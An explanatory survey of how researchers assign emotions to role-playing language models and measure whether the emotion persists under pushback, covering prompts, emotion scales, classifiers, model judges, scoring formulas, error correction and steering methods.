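# Testing whether role-playing language models keep an assigned emotion when the other party pushes back

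## What it means to assign an emotion to a language model

A large language model is a program that continues the text it receives. Most people use one as an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers politely and helpfully. The same program can also play a character, such as a customer whose parcel never came, a patient afraid of surgery, or a debt collector who keeps his temper. Researchers call this role-playing, and they often assign the character a mood as well as a job and a history. For example, a customer who is assigned anger should still be angry ten minutes into the conversation.

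Getting a language model to express an assigned emotion is harder over a whole conversation than in one reply. The other party apologises, argues, flatters or threatens, and the model writes each new line based on the whole conversation so far. Tests of emotional role-play measure how these messages affect the assigned emotion.

The assigned emotion is a property of the text, and the research doesn't require anyone to believe that a model feels angry. In *Deal Me Maybe*, a study of models haggling over prices, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) call emotion a "conditioning variable", meaning that the experimenter sets it in the instructions and varies it to see what else changes.

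### How a role reaches the model

An application's developer usually assigns the model a role in the system prompt, a block of instructions. *Mid-conversation system messages*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains that the system prompt comes before every message in the conversation. The conversation history follows, alternating between "user" and "assistant" messages. The model generates its next reply from both the system prompt and the history.

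The model keeps no memory of its own between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the connection between application and model as stateless, which means that the application normally sends the entire conversation with each request. (A newer option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes, so the application doesn't have to resend it.) If the model plays an angry customer, the input for its first reply is the system prompt and the shop's greeting. The input for its second reply also includes the first angry reply and the shop's apology. By the twentieth reply, the instruction to be angry is still the same few lines at the top, but nineteen exchanges now follow it, and half the messages in them are the other party's.

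The other half consists of the character's own earlier lines, which also affect its next reply. After one conciliatory reply, the model is continuing a text in which the customer has already begun to soften. Researchers can use this effect by supplying earlier "assistant" lines that the model didn't write. For example, *Don't Get Too Excited* (Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) starts each conversation between two models with a ready-made greeting that matches the speaker's assigned mood.

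Role-play also reverses the usual roles of helper and customer. The model writes the customer's lines as the assistant, and the service agent's lines arrive as user messages. Anthropic's rule gives system instructions precedence over a conflicting user message, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar ranking called the "chain of command". Under both, a developer's system instruction to "stay angry" should outrank a service agent's "please calm down". OpenAI adds that its document describes intended behaviour, which its models do not yet fully match.

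When nobody assigns a role, the model uses its default tone. OpenAI treats this tone, which includes warmth and professionalism, as a starting point that developers and users may steer. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a single sentence that sets a role makes a difference. In one hand-picked example from *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), a small open model, Qwen3-4B, receives the same gushing compliment under three system prompts. With an emotional prompt, it replies about a fluttering heart and a warm hug from the inside. With a calm prompt, it gives brief thanks and offers help. With an empty prompt, its reply is friendly and rather effusive, so the model's tone can be emotional even without instructions, though it is far from angry.

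### The parts of an emotional directive

The emotional directive is the part of the instructions that fixes which emotion to show, how strongly and for how long. Luca and colleagues build theirs from a label, a behavioural instruction and an order to show the emotion throughout the conversation. They put it at the end of a system prompt that also covers the character's background, goal, constraints and general conduct. An invented prompt for an angry customer could look like this:

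> You are Dana. Your new washing machine has arrived broken for the second time, and you are writing to the shop's support desk. Emotion: anger. Use short, sharp sentences, reject excuses and demand your money back. Stay angry in every reply until the conversation ends.

"Emotion: anger" is the label. The sentence about short, sharp sentences is the behavioural instruction, and the last sentence is the order to persist. The text before the label is ordinary role-setting.

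A label alone leaves open how the model should express anger in, for example, a complaint about a washing machine. A behavioural instruction specifies how to act, but a model can follow it without showing the emotion. In *Deal Me Maybe*, the instruction for anger is "Respond firmly; resist aggressive discount requests; reinforce value." A shop assistant could do all of this while remaining courteous. The instruction also contains bargaining tactics, so if angry characters strike different deals, the cause may be the tactics rather than the anger. Luca and colleagues therefore also ran a version that assigned the emotion without further instruction.

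An instruction that assigns an emotion to a model can easily omit any requirement to maintain it. Fazzi and colleagues use a directive that begins with "Currently", describes how the character is feeling, and asks for replies that reflect this mood, but includes nothing about how long the mood should last. If the character has cheered up by the fifteenth exchange, the emotion has certainly changed, but it is harder to argue that the model disobeyed its instructions.

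"Neutral" also means different things in the two studies. Luca and colleagues create their neutral condition by deleting the whole directive, so their neutral characters speak in the model's default tone. Fazzi and colleagues treat neutral as a mood like the others and explicitly ask for it in the prompt. The two conditions may therefore produce quite different text.

### Labels and scales

One of the two common ways to specify an emotion is with a discrete label from a short list. Most lists are based on the six basic emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman proposed: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Luca and colleagues use all of these except disgust. *EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026), a system for emotionally charged negotiations, uses all six and adds neutral.

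Emotion labels are easy to write into a prompt and for a reader to check, but they are coarse. Harmon-Jones, Bastian and Harmon-Jones (2016) point out in *The Discrete Emotions Questionnaire* that people who sort emotion words into groups put rage, irritation and exasperation together with anger. A model playing an angry customer could therefore go from rage to mild irritation and still match its label, even though the emotion had become much weaker.

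The other way is to place the emotion on scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to excited. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) contains human ratings of about 55,000 English words and phrases on these scales, each running from −1 to 1. "Banquet" has higher valence than "funeral", and "nervous" has higher arousal than "lazy". The scales are largely independent. For example, "party" is high on both, "flower" is high in valence but low in arousal, and "murderer" is low in valence but high in arousal.

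Fazzi and colleagues say that models cannot reliably turn a raw valence score into a tone of voice, so they divide each scale, which in their version runs from 0 to 1, into five bands and describe each band in words. A valence of 0.1 with an arousal of 0.9 becomes a "very negative (unpleasant)" emotion at a "very excited" level. Five bands on each scale give 25 moods. At the bottom of the valence scale, a very calm character's greeting is "Oh it's you again. Why bother?" and a very excited character's is "Oh, fantastic! Another disaster waiting to happen!"

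Scales of pleasantness and arousal measure the strength of an emotion well but are poor at distinguishing one kind from another. Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and high in arousal. Harmon-Jones and colleagues separate them by what they incline people to do, since anger usually goes with approach and fear with withdrawal. If Dana stops shouting and starts to panic, her position on the two scales may hardly change, although she is now a different sort of customer. A third scale, dominance, which runs from powerless to in control, helps tell the two emotions apart, but Fazzi and colleagues leave it out because dominance is often hard to judge from text alone. Harmon-Jones and colleagues see value in both labels and scales. Using both seems right for testing a role-play, because a label would show Dana's change to panic and the arousal scale would show her rage fading into irritation.

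### Compliance, stability and realism

Suppose Dana has now sent ten messages. To check compliance, a researcher can ask whether each message shows the anger the directive calls for. To check stability, the researcher can ask whether the emotion stays the same across the ten messages, regardless of the directive. To check realism, the researcher can compare the messages with what a person would plausibly write after receiving two broken washing machines.

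A model can do well on some of compliance, stability and realism while failing on others. If it ignores the instruction to be angry and writes ten courteous messages, it is perfectly stable but not compliant. If it rages for four messages and then thanks the agent for his patience, it complied at first but was unstable overall. A model that sends the same tirade in capital letters ten times is compliant and stable but doesn't resemble a real customer. A finding that a model is "emotionally consistent" could therefore describe either the courteous model or the one that repeats its tirade.

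Research on role-play in general makes similar divisions. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores a character's lines for agreement with the description in the prompt and, separately, for agreement with each other. Both scores cover the whole persona, of which emotion is only one part. *Sentipolis* (2026), on simulated societies of model-driven characters, uses separate rubrics for believability and emotional continuity. For fictional characters, the standard of realism can be quite specific because there is an original to compare with. In *EmoCharacter*, Feng, Xie and colleagues (2025) call the match between a model's emotions and those of the character it portrays "emotional fidelity."

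Realism can also conflict with the directive. Real customers calm down, at least when somebody fixes the problem. Whether Dana may calm down depends on how her directive ends.

### Fixed and conditional directives

"Stay angry throughout" is a fixed directive. "Soften only if the agent solves the problem" is a conditional one. The same reply can be right under one and wrong under the other:

| What the agent does | Dana's next message | Under "stay angry throughout" | Under "soften only if the agent solves the problem" |
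|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises warmly, offers nothing | Still angry | Correct | Correct |
| Apologises warmly, offers nothing | Softer | Failure | Failure |
| Refunds the money | Still angry | Correct | Depends on the reading |
| Refunds the money | Softer | Failure | Correct |

The uncertain cell comes from the phrase "only if", which literally permits Dana to soften after a refund but doesn't require her to. Most people who write such a line probably mean that she should soften, so a researcher has to decide which reading to use before scoring anything.

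A conditional directive also requires the model to judge whether the condition has been met while it holds the emotion. If Dana relents when the agent merely promises to look into a refund, the model may have lost the anger, or it may have kept it and mistaken the promise for a solution. The transcript looks the same in both cases. An experimenter could avoid this ambiguity by choosing when to order the softening. Anthropic's interface lets developers of applications on several recent Claude models insert a new system instruction partway through a conversation, and Anthropic gives changes of persona as one use for it. Developers can also write out the conditions in advance. Anthropic's *Keep Claude in character with role prompting and prefilling* recommends listing common scenarios and their expected responses in the prompt.

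Some systems are built on the assumption that emotions should change. *RLVER* (2025) trains more empathetic chatbots using simulated users, whose prompt refers to "real-time changing emotions" and includes the user's current emotion and reaction to the chatbot's latest message. The marking scheme in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) distinguishes stability of identity, values and role from emotional development, and reserves the top mark for development that is gradual and grounded in events. If Dana obeyed "stay angry throughout" exactly, a judge using that scheme would find very little to reward. A high or low score under such a scheme is therefore weak evidence of whether a model obeyed a fixed directive.

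### Counterparts, and who needs the emotion to last

The counterpart is whoever the role-playing model talks to, which can be a person, a fixed script or another model. A script delivers the same lines whatever Dana writes, which makes comparison simple. A second model responds to what she writes, and its tone may shift as it does.

Counterparts also differ in manner. A neutral counterpart, such as the scripted partner in the first experiment by Fazzi and colleagues, supplies turns to answer and little else. Kind counterparts apologise and sympathise, and hostile ones insult, blame or threaten. Manipulative counterparts use ploys such as false urgency or a show of helplessness. Long and colleagues give their simulated opponents several such strategies: pressure through deadlines and scarcity, playing the victim, and threats that escalate to ultimatums.

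Which of these counts as pressure depends on the assigned emotion. Insults give an angry customer more reason to be angry, but they test whether a debt collector can stay calm. For Dana, a nice agent is the harder test. The result of a test against a "difficult" counterpart is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which emotion was assigned.

Training simulations are one use for emotions that last. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas* includes a simulated therapy patient named Henry, a 47-year-old construction manager who has a hard time expressing his feelings. If Henry opens up at the first gentle question, a trainee therapist gets no practice with reticent patients. Companies that build service agents can also test them on simulated customers before real customers use them. If a simulated customer calms down unprompted, the agent will wrongly appear to have soothed her.

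In negotiation research, the assigned emotion is the experimental treatment, so if it fades halfway through, the later offers no longer reflect the assigned condition. In practice, negotiators may need composure more than anger. Long and colleagues have in mind debt collection, scheduling surgery with distressed families, disaster rescue, and robots that coax anxious children to bed. Their system chooses the negotiator's emotion again at every turn, so the negotiator has to express the emotion chosen for that turn but hardly needs to sustain one across turns.

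Writers of interactive fiction want characters whose feelings change with the plot. A prompt in *Staying In Character* (2026) has slots for the character's "current emotional state" and a description of the current situation, and the software can update both as the story goes on.

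## How emotional compliance and drift are scored

To score an emotional role-play, an instrument first assigns an emotion label or a number to each of the character's replies, and a formula then combines these into a score for the whole conversation. The instrument may mislabel an angry reply as joyful, and the formula may fail to distinguish a customer who calms down from one who grows angrier.

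### Emotion classifiers

An emotion classifier is usually a small language model trained on texts with emotion labels. It gives a piece of text a label from a fixed list, often with a probability for each label. Classifiers need little compute and are easy to reproduce, but many process one message at a time, without the rest of the conversation.

*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) shows what this can lead to. The study analysed 2,025 text disputes between people playing a buyer and a seller, in a scenario close to Dana's. The buyer has received the wrong basketball jersey, and the seller refuses a refund. One classifier, a version of Google's T5 model trained on tweets, labelled "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy. It also labelled "Huh?" as joy, because it had no neutral label and had to assign an emotion to every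 message.

Rakshit and colleagues compared this classifier with GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024. They prompted GPT-4o to divide a total weight of one among seven labels, which included neutral and replaced T5's "love" with "compassion". The prompt also included the earlier messages and a few examples the researchers had labelled. They checked both models' scores against participants' ratings of how much frustration each side had expressed. GPT-4o's average anger score correlated with these ratings at 0.544 and T5's at 0.294. For fear, the correlations were 0.360 and 0.026.

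Rakshit and colleagues then used the emotion scores to predict how the disputants felt about the outcome. T5's scores explained 11.2% of the variation in this. Switching to GPT-4o raised the figure to 25.0%, using the new labels raised it to 25.8%, and including the earlier messages raised it to 26.7%. The earlier messages therefore added little, but these predictions used averages over a whole dispute, and context may matter more for scoring single replies. For the same reason, the correlations with frustration are good evidence that GPT-4o can tell an angry dispute from a calm one, but weaker evidence that it labels individual messages correctly. Rakshit and colleagues also had people rate 100 single messages, and GPT-4o and three other general models mostly matched those ratings better than T5 did.

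People wrote all of those messages, but in a role-play test a model writes the text. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (Alsadhan, 2026) trained a classifier on human texts labelled with ten emotions, then applied it to tweets written by six language models. It measured performance with F1, which combines the share of the classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.77 on human text and 0.18 on model text. One trained on model text scored 0.77 on model text and 0.21 on human text. The models evidently expressed emotions consistently, but with different cues from the human writers. A classifier trained on both kinds of text scored 0.71 on human text and 0.73 on model text.

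The 0.18 figure probably overstates the problem for role-play. Alsadhan's prompts forbade the models to name the emotion or use a direct synonym, but the human writers had no such rule. The human texts also came from four datasets, two of which covered only irony or only sarcasm, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart. The tweets date from the winter of 2024–25 and have no conversation around them. The emotion results cover only English. In Arabic, Alsadhan studied personality instead, and the classifier trained on human text did slightly better on model text (0.54) than on human text (0.45).

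Even so, a classifier that is accurate on human text may not be as accurate on a role-playing model's text, and its accuracy may vary between models. When Alsadhan trained and tested classifiers on model text, F1 was 0.95 for GPT-4o's tweets and 0.72 for Llama 3's. If GPT-4o seemed better than Llama 3 at playing an angry customer, some of the gap could come from the classifier.

### Valence and arousal regression

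Fazzi and colleagues applied a regression model, which outputs numbers instead of labels, to their role-playing models. It comes from Mendes and Martins (2023), *Quantifying Valence and Arousal in Text with Multilingual Pre-trained Transformers*. For each text, it returns a valence score and an arousal score, both between 0 and 1. Mendes and Martins trained it on 128,987 items in 13 languages that people had rated on the two scales. About three quarters of the items were single words, and the rest were short texts.

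On items outside its training data, the largest version's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.70 for arousal, with average errors of 0.08 and 0.09. Fazzi and colleagues use five bands, each 0.2 wide, so a typical error is a little under half a band. They quote a lower correlation for valence, 0.592, and a similar one for arousal, 0.719, and note that both fall short of human accuracy.

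Mendes and Martins found arousal harder to predict than valence, and cite earlier research in which human raters also disagreed more about arousal. Text may carry less information about it. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), people rated speeches either from video or from a transcript. Average sentiment ratings from the two sources correlated at 0.711, but arousal ratings correlated at only 0.119. This is acceptable in a test of text chat, because the agent sees only the customer's text. But in a test of a voice assistant, an arousal score based on the transcript is poor evidence of how agitated the character sounds.

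A regression model trained to minimise squared error, as this one was, generally gives predictions that vary less than the ratings it learned from, so a furious reply may receive a middling score. If a role-playing model's replies score as only mildly angry, part of that mildness may come from the scoring model. A researcher can check this by scoring some plainly furious lines written by people.

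General language models can also be prompted to rate valence and arousal. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5 in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*. The competition used essays and lists of feeling words by American service workers, who had rated their own feelings. Their system ranked first overall, with correlations of 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal. In early trials the model tended to choose values that were too strong, so the team told it to pick the weakest value that the text supported. A prompted model and a trained regressor may therefore err in opposite directions on the same angry reply.

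### Model judges with rubrics

A model judge scores a reply using a rubric, which is a written description of what to look for and how to score it. The judge is usually also given the conversation that led to the reply. Its output can be a label, a score from 1 to 5, or a verdict with reasons. Judges suit conditional directives well because the rubric can include a check for whether the agent refunded the money before Dana softened. A classifier that processes one reply at a time can't check this.

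Evidence on how well judges match people is mixed. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a GPT-5.1 judge's scores for role-playing correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, close to the 0.88 correlation between the annotators themselves. However, the scores were for role-playing in general, not emotion. *PersonaEval* (2025) found that models were worse than people at the more basic task of working out from a dialogue which character is speaking. Transcripts of a role-play test normally name the speakers, which should help, but a judge that confused them could count the service agent's irritation as Dana's.

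Repeated runs of the same judge model are no substitute for a panel of human raters. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) describes 20 runs of GPT-4o as stand-ins for 20 participants. On one set of images, the model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal, but they varied less from run to run than human ratings did from person to person. If all 20 runs label a reply as angry, the label may still be wrong, because the runs may share the same error.

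*MERRY* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses five models from different companies to label emotions. It studies models that play characters from Chinese television series and describe the character's face, gestures and voice as well as writing the lines. Each of the five models labels every part of a reply twice, choosing among 13 emotions, and a label counts if it receives at least seven of the ten votes. On 100 sampled replies, Wang and colleagues compared the result with the votes of five people using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.721 for the reply as a whole and between 0.656 and 0.709 for face, gestures and voice separately.

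When no label gets seven votes, Wang and colleagues mark the line as ambiguous and leave it out. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it is risky when measuring drift. A customer moving from rage to resignation will probably write a few lines that judges disagree on, and leaving those out could hide when she changed. Counting ambiguous lines as their own category would be safer.

The choice of labels also greatly affects the score. Wang and colleagues compare each model's emotion with the character's emotion in the original scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the five models they tested without further training, had an F1 of 0.279 when the exact emotion had to match and 0.608 when only its general tendency did. A compliance score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of match a study used.

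*MERRY* also questions a judge in a different way to score consistency with the role, but not emotion. The judge is asked to look for evidence that the reply fits the character and evidence that it doesn't, rather than to give a score. A reply with only supporting evidence scores 5, and one with only contrary evidence scores 1. If there is evidence of both kinds, the score is 4, 3 or 2, depending on which kind is more plentiful. Wang and colleagues exclude replies with no evidence either way.

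With this method, alpha between the judges and three human raters was 0.745 for the character's experiences, 0.619 for personality and 0.721 for relationships. When the same judges gave ordinary scores with explanations, alpha was 0.558, 0.386 and 0.482. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the human raters also listed evidence for and against. Raters who simply scored the replies might have agreed more with judges who simply scored them too. Wang and colleagues did not test the method on emotion, but it would be easy to adapt. The judge would quote the words in Dana's reply that express anger and those that don't fit it.

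### Questionnaires answered in role, and human raters

A researcher can also pause the conversation and ask Dana how she feels, for example by having her rate her anger from 1 to 5. The model receives the conversation so far along with the questions, and outputs a rating in Dana's voice. The questions can come from questionnaires that psychologists have developed for people, such as the one by Harmon-Jones and colleagues.

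These answers may overstate compliance. The system prompt still contains "Stay angry in every reply", so the model can report great anger even if its messages to the agent have become polite. For this reason, it makes sense to compare self-reports with an observer's scores. The questions can also change what they measure, because if they stay in the conversation history, they serve as reminders of the anger and may bring it back. A researcher can avoid this by asking them in a copy of the conversation and continuing with the original.

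Human raters read the transcript and choose labels or give ratings. Most research judges other instruments against human raters, although they often misjudge what a writer felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, choosing from 28 labels. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Average F1 against the writers' own labels was 0.32 for raters of the same age group, gender and race as the writer, 0.28 for other raters, and 0.40 for the models.

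These low figures matter less for role-play than they may seem to, because raters only have to judge whether a reader would find Dana's messages angry, and there is no writer behind them whose feelings a rater could miss. The study is still a reason to use few and distinct labels, have several people rate each reply, and report how well they agree. Raters should not know which emotion the model was told to show, because someone who expects anger is more likely to find it. For the same reason, a model judge's prompt should leave out the directive when the task is to name the emotion.

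### From ten replies to one score

Suppose a model playing Dana sends ten replies. A classifier assigns each reply an emotion label, and a regression model rates its valence from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). The target valence for her anger is 2.

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | angry | angry | angry | angry | angry | angry | neutral | neutral | joyful | joyful |
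| Valence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Distance from target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

A second model, also told to be angry, sends ten joyful replies with a valence of 7. The usual scores for the two conversations are as follows:

| Score | How to calculate it | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | Replies with the assigned label, divided by all replies | 0.60 | 0 |
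| Mean distance from target | Average distance between valence and target | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Early-versus-late difference | Mean valence of replies 6–10 minus mean valence of replies 1–5 | 5.4 − 2.4 = 3.0 | 0 |
| First failing turn | Number of the first reply without the assigned label | 7 | 1 |
| Last-turn compliance | 1 if the last reply has the assigned label, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label stability | Neighbouring pairs of replies with the same label, divided by all such pairs | 7/9 = 0.78 | 1 |

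The second model never complies with the assigned emotion, but its tone never changes, so its early-versus-late difference is zero. A model that stayed furious throughout would also score zero. Any score that measures a shift in tone without comparing the tone to the assigned emotion has this limitation.

Label accuracy and mean distance don't depend on the order of the replies. If the first model had gone from joyful to angry, both scores would be unchanged, but the early-versus-late difference would be −3.0 and last-turn compliance would be 1. The early-versus-late difference may not show that a customer cheered up mid-conversation if they are furious again by the end.

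In the first conversation, valence starts to rise at the fourth reply, showing the anger weakening three replies before the label changes. But a change from anger to fear might show only in the label.

Fazzi and colleagues also use rank correlation, which measures whether characters assigned higher valence produced text with higher valence. It requires many conversations with different assigned moods. A model whose replies were always two points too cheerful would still have a perfect rank correlation, so they separately report the offset from the assigned value.

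The first failing turn is easy to understand but very sensitive to classifier errors. Suppose a model is angry in all ten replies of a conversation, and the classifier recognises 80% of angry replies. If its errors are independent, it has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of labelling every reply correctly. The other 89% of conversations would wrongly show a failure. Counting a failure only after two misses in a row cuts this to about 27%. Conversations without a failure need their own entry, such as "none within ten turns", because "10" would suggest that the model failed on the last turn.

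For some purposes, persistence is the wrong thing to measure. Wang and colleagues want to know whether a character's emotions change in the way that the original character's did. Following Feng and colleagues, they count how often the character goes from each emotion to each other emotion, both between replies and within them. They then compare the proportions for the model (p) with those for the original character (q), using the Hellinger distance:

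distance = √( Σ (√p − √q)² ) ÷ √2

The sum covers all possible transitions, including staying in the same emotion. The distance is 0 if the two patterns are identical and 1 if they share no transitions. If a real customer stayed angry in half of her transitions and went from angry to neutral in the other half, the pattern of a model that obeyed "stay angry throughout" would be at a distance of 0.54 from hers.

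### Correcting for the instrument's errors

If researchers know how often a classifier makes mistakes, they can correct the overall score without knowing which labels are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a formula from 1978 to model judges, and the formula works equally well for classifiers. It requires the classifier's sensitivity, which is the share of truly angry replies it labels angry, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of other replies it labels angry.

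true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, an observed accuracy of 0.60 is corrected to (0.60 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or about 0.71. For example, if 71 of 100 replies are truly angry, the classifier labels about 57 of them as angry and mislabels about 3 of the other 29 as angry, for a total of 60. A model that was always angry would score only 0.80 with this classifier, and one that was never angry would still score 0.10. Uncorrected scores therefore understate the difference between obedient and disobedient models.

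With only ten replies, the 95% confidence interval around a corrected score of 0.71 would run from about 0.28 to 1, even if the error rates were known exactly. A researcher therefore needs many conversations, and more than a calculation that treats replies as independent would suggest, because replies within a conversation resemble each other.

The error rates are also uncertain, since they come from a sample of hand-labelled replies. In this example, if the sample contained 100 angry replies and 100 others, the corrected score would be uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction, however many conversations the classifier scored. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small sample and then labelling more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty, which here would be the angry replies. The sample should come from the role-playing model, because Alsadhan's results show that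 error rates measured on human text could be badly wrong for model text.

### Separating pressure from the length of the conversation

A model that becomes less angry after ten hostile or soothing messages might also have become less angry after ten neutral ones. To check this, researchers can run a matched conversation with the same model, directive, opening and number of turns, in which the counterpart stays neutral.

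Suppose compliance falls by 0.10 with a neutral counterpart, from 0.90 to 0.80, and by 0.40 under pressure, from 0.90 to 0.50. Pressure then accounts for 0.30 of the second fall. Without the neutral conversations, a researcher would attribute the whole 0.40 to pressure.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, use a similar design for a different purpose. They compare pairs of simulated conversations that share the same original user session, opening message, files and AI agent, but differ in one part of the simulated user's set-up. Each conversation then develops freely, so the two can diverge as they would in practice.

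In a test of emotion, the counterpart's messages should be about equally long in both conditions, because an insulting message three times as long adds text to the model's input as well as hostility. Compliance should be about the same in both conditions before the pressure starts. Since a model's output is partly random, it also helps to run the neutral condition twice and measure how much the results differ. If the directive is conditional, the researcher has to score each reply against what the directive requires at that point.

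The difference of 0.30 applies to compliance scores that are free of classifier error. Mistakes by the classifier in the earlier example shrink every difference to 70% of its true size, so the uncorrected difference would be 0.21. Dividing by 0.7 corrects for this if the classifier is equally accurate in both conditions.

Correcting for a judge's errors can do harm if the correction assumes the same error rates for two models when the rates actually differ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case where a judge scoring biology questions could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones for one model (sensitivity minus false-positive rate of 0.094) but did much better for the other (0.382). Comparing the models with shared error rates favored the wrong one with high confidence.

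The same could happen when comparing neutral conversations with pressure. Suppose true compliance is 0.80 in both, so pressure has no effect. But under pressure the model expresses anger through icy sarcasm, and the classifier's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%. The observed scores are then 0.66 and 0.50. Correcting both with the error rates from the neutral conversations gives 0.80 and 0.57, which widens a false difference of 0.16 to 0.23. To avoid this, researchers can label some replies by hand in each condition and compare the error rates before combining them.

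### Testing the scores with planted faults

Another way to test a metric is to deliberately add faults to the simulated user and see whether the score falls. Zhou and colleagues did this with simulated users who ask an AI agent to build things such as web apps and games. They tested ten faults, including pursuing a different goal, stopping too early, approving broken work, writing in a contrasting style and switching language.

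A set of metrics counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its metrics fell reliably. Of three earlier sets, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. Zhou and colleagues then presented a new set that detected all ten. They had designed it in response to the gaps in the earlier sets, so its perfect result on the same faults is less impressive than it would be on faults someone else had chosen.

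None of the ten faults concerned emotion. The closest was the change of writing style, which VISTA missed. Zhou and colleagues report how often the normal conversation in a pair scored higher than the faulty one, counting ties as half, so 0.50 is no better than chance. For the change of style, the best metric in the new set reached 0.70, against 0.60 for SimulatorArena and 0.51 for VISTA. Metrics like these can show that a large group of simulated users has a problem, but they are much less useful for identifying which conversations are faulty. When Zhou and colleagues pooled five faults of this kind and set the threshold to reject 95% of the faulty conversations, the best metric also rejected 90% of the normal ones.

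The older metrics performed even worse on simulated users who approved broken work. VISTA's best metric for this fault almost always scored groups of these users higher than groups of normal simulated users. The fault resembles a problem in emotional role-play, where an angry customer is satisfied with an apology and forgets about the refund. A metric that doesn't check whether the agent has earned the approval may rate an agreeable simulated user as consistent and realistic.

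The method would transfer easily to emotion. A researcher could replace "anger" with "joy" in Dana's directive, delete the sentence telling her to stay angry, or ask for mild irritation instead of rage, and then check whether the compliance score falls each time. The change from rage to irritation would probably be the hardest for a classifier to detect, because irritation still counts as anger on a short list of emotions.

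## Tests on single replies and fixed scenes

The simplest test of an emotional directive gives a model the directive and one message, and a researcher scores the reply. For example, *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) uses the system prompt "Always reply in anger" with a user message about a brainstorming session that went well. Nothing in the message provokes anger and nobody objects to the model's tone, so the reply shows whether the model follows the directive at all.

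Fixed items like this one make models easy to compare, and the researcher knows in advance which emotion to look for. But as with a scripted counterpart, nobody reacts to what the model writes. If Dana's first message to the shop is too mild, a real agent may thank her for her patience, which could make her second message even milder. A fixed test misses this effect, so a good score is evidence that a model can express an emotion, but not that it will keep expressing it.

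### Setting the emotion and its strength

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) assigned emotions such as anger, fear, guilt and joy to four open models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. In open-ended tasks, the models described their feelings, recounted an invented memory or completed an ambiguous situation, and GPT-4o labelled the emotion in each response. The models also answered multiple-choice questions about their current emotion.

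They compared prompting with methods that change the model itself. One of these is vector injection. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers that separates, say, angry text from other text, and push the model along it while it writes:

new state = old state + β × (direction ÷ length of direction)

A larger β should give a stronger emotion. Another method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on emotional text, and the number of training steps sets the strength of the emotion. The table gives results for the smaller Llama 3.1, with fluency rated by GPT-4o.

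| Method | Strength setting | Open-ended replies with the assigned emotion | Correct self-reports | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | Medium | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Instruction only | High | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Instruction with examples | Medium | 84.6% | 100% | 4.7 |
| Instruction with examples | High | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Vector injection, two middle layers | β = 3 | 50.3% | 85.7% | 4.8 |
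| Vector injection, two middle layers | β = 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Vector injection, all layers | β = 0.55 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Vector injection, all layers | β = 0.80 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 2,048 steps | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |

With a plain instruction, about a quarter of the replies did not show the assigned emotion, even though the other party was not pushing back. Adding examples of the emotion to the prompt halved the failures at the high setting. The other three models showed the same general pattern.

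The model's self-reports did not reliably match its replies. Under prompting, it always picked the assigned emotion from the list, even in conditions where a quarter of its open-ended replies lacked that emotion. With vector injection into all layers at the lower strength, 72.7% of replies showed the emotion, but almost no self-reports named it.

Prompting controlled the strength of an emotion less well than its kind. Banayeeanzade and colleagues added words such as "slightly" or "intensely" to the instruction. These changed how strong the tone seemed, but the share of replies with the right emotion stayed about the same. The words the model chose in memory and word-completion tasks hardly changed in valence, arousal or dominance. With vector injection, the emotion grew steadily as β rose, but the text got worse. The highest accuracy in the table, 92.4%, came with a fluency score of 2.4,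 well below the 4 that the researchers required to trust a result.

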